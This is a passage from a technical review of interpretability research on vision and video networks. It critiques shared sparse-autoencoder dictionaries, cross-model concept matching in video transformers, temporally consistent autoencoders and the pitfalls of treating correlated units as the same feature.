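The last two columns compare the shared dictionary with dictionaries each trained on a single network. A feature counts as found if its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its counterpart. The last column gives the average cosine similarity.

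Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training discovers features that separate training may miss. That may be true, but two autoencoders trained separately on the same network can also learn different features. The paper compares the overlap between jointly and separately learned features, around 30%, with a baseline of random directions, which gave no matches. The overlap between two separately trained autoencoders for one network would be a more useful baseline. If that were also around 30%, joint training would have changed very little.

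They also report that the most important features are the most widely shared, with a correlation of 0.63 between a feature's importance and the number of times it fires in all three networks at once. Some of this correlation follows from how the two measures are defined. Suppose two features activate equally strongly when they fire, and half of each one's firings are shared, but one fires ten times as often. It will have ten times as many shared firings and, because importance here grows with the square of average activation, 100 times the importance.

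Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that a shared dictionary favours shared features. A feature that helps reconstruct the activations of all three networks reduces the total error more than one that helps with a single network. A subtler bias arises because the ViT's encoder learns to reconstruct DinoV2's activations as well as the ViT's own. If the ViT's activations contain enough information to predict that a DinoV2 feature is present, the encoder will learn to switch that feature on, even if the ViT itself has no such feature.

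Some features fired almost only in one network. These differences are fairly convincing because the method is biased towards similarity. DinoV2 had features for converging perspective lines and for the top faces of boxes. SigLIP had one that responded both to star shapes and to the word "star", which makes sense for a network trained on captions.

The shared dictionary also gives feature visualisation units that are meant to correspond across networks. Thasarathan and colleagues synthesise one image per network to maximise the same feature, with MACO as the prior, and call this coordinated activation maximisation. For simple features such as curves, DinoV2's images had much larger patterns than the other networks' images. For "brown grass", some networks' images included birds, which suggests that the feature also responds to animals in those networks. Using the same prior makes the comparison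 fairer, but MACO doesn't work equally well on every network. The difference in scale therefore needs checking on real images, for example by measuring each network's response to curves of several sizes.

### Concepts shared by video transformers

Matching features in video is harder because a feature can extend over time. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, divide each video into connected regions that can move and change shape from frame to frame. The regions come from the network's activations, so they reflect what the network groups together. The researchers then cluster similar regions across 30 videos, and each cluster is a concept. To find which concepts matter, they hide large random sets of concepts thousands of times and record how the network's performance changes.

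They mostly cluster the keys in the attention layers, where Ghiasi and colleagues' visualisations showed only static. The two results are compatible because Ghiasi and colleagues visualised single entries of the keys, whose axes are arbitrary, while clustering uses all of a head's entries together.

Kowal and colleagues compared four video transformers. TCOW tracks hidden objects and was trained on synthetic videos. Two others are versions of VideoMAE, one trained to classify actions and one trained without labels. The fourth, InternVideo, was trained on captioned videos and images. The researchers matched concepts by how much the regions they cover in the same videos overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the total area covered. Among the most important 15% of concepts, they found 40 that matched across all four networks, with an average overlap of 17.1%. The average for all possible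 combinations was 0.6%.

An overlap of 17% among four regions is better than it sounds. Four regions of equal size would overlap by that much if 45% of each were common to all four and they didn't otherwise overlap. But the researchers had already discarded everything below 15%, so the average was bound to be higher than that. It would be more useful to know how many matches would pass the same threshold by chance, which the 0.6% average doesn't show.

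The shared concepts in early layers divided the video into fixed regions of space and time, those in middle layers followed individual objects, and those in some deep layers picked out events, such as a container before something falls into it. All the networks except TCOW had concepts that tracked hands. The early matches are the least informative about what the networks have learned, because any two networks that divide the frame into similar regions will match regardless of what the video shows.

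The four networks are also not fully independent, because two of them are versions of VideoMAE with the same design and dataset. The shared concepts came from videos of only two actions, rolling something across a flat surface and dropping something behind something. The method works poorly for anything spread across the whole frame, which would include camera motion. Kowal and colleagues inspect the concepts by highlighting regions of real videos, so nobody has yet checked the concepts against synthesised videos.

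### Sparse autoencoders lose track of time

Standard sparse autoencoders treat every patch in every frame of a video as unrelated to the rest, which can make their features inconsistent from frame to frame. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on VideoMAE and on DINOv2, which processes each frame as a separate image. In DINOv2, the correlation between a feature's values in consecutive frames fell 36%, from 0.435 for the raw activations to 0.277 for the autoencoder's features. For example, a feature for a hand pushing an object might fire in frame 3, vanish in frame 4 and return in frame 6.

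The cause is the rule that keeps only the strongest features. Suppose two features have strengths 0.51 and 0.49 in one frame and 0.49 and 0.51 in the next. The network's activations have barely changed, but an autoencoder that keeps one feature per patch would switch completely from the first to the second. These autoencoders keep 64 of 6,144 features, and those near the cut-off switch in and out in the same way.

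Dokme and Vishwanath added a training term that rewards similar features at the same position in consecutive frames, and different features elsewhere. They also tried a nested dictionary, in which the first fifth of the features must reconstruct the activations on its own. Action accuracy in the table is the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only the features.

| DINOv2 features | Variance explained | Correlation between frames | Action accuracy |
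|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard autoencoder | 45.4% | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Standard, smoothed afterwards | – | 0.280 | 7.1% |
| With the temporal term | 32.0% | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Temporal term and nested dictionary | 33.4% | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for coherence | 28.1% | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The last version is steadier over time than DINOv2. This may help in following an object through a clip, but it does not describe the network faithfully. Similarly, a video synthesised under a strong temporal penalty can move more slowly than the motion that activates the unit most. The last version also leaves 72% of the variance unexplained. The temporal term relies on each position showing much the same thing from one frame to the next, which is less often true when the camera moves.

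Dokme and Vishwanath trained a separate dictionary for each network, so they didn't match features between the two. They did find that a standard score can mislead when used to compare such dictionaries. It rates whether a feature has a single meaning by measuring how similar its top clips are in the network's own activations. VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's between 0.32 and 0.37. When similarity was measured with CLIP instead, both scored about 0.68. As with FID, the apparent difference came largely from measuring each network with its own activations.

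### When a match isn't the same feature

All of these matches depend on the choice of inputs. Suppose one network has a dog detector and another has a grass detector. On 50 photographs of dogs on grass and 50 with neither, the two units are perfectly correlated. On 100 photographs divided equally among dogs on grass, dogs indoors, empty lawns and empty rooms, their correlation is zero. A search that uses generated pictures of one ImageNet class at a time, as in *Rosetta Neurons*, is particularly likely to find such coincidental matches.

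Whole-layer scores have the same weakness. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that a network's training objective strongly affects whether similarities measured on one dataset hold on another. The universal autoencoder, trained on ImageNet, explained 59% of the variance in the ViT's activations on ImageNet, but only 46% on textures and 45% on celebrity faces. For DinoV2, the share fell less, from 77% to 69% on textures and 75% on faces.

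Two units that give the same output for every input may still compute it differently. A network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons, or as 2·ReLU(x) − x, which takes one neuron and a residual connection. The universality hypothesis covers both features and circuits, but matching responses are evidence only for the features, because they can't distinguish between such circuits. To compare circuits, researchers have to trace the connections, as the residual replacement study did for one curve detector.

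Another approach tests whether one network can use another's activations. In model stitching, researchers join the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer, then measure how well the combined network performs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares stitching with CKA, and repeats both measurements on images synthesised by model inversion. The first network represents these images the same way as the original photographs, but the second network may not. On such images, CKA and stitching could give very different estimates of how similar two networks are.

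Synthesised images could test individual matches between units. A researcher could optimise an image to strongly activate a unit in a ResNet, feed the image to a transformer, and check whether the matching unit responds, then repeat the test in the other direction. Strong responses both ways would be better evidence of a match than correlated responses to photographs, because an optimised image can show a dog without the grass that often appears with dogs in photographs. A weak response would be harder to interpret, since the image might also contain noise that only the first network responds to.
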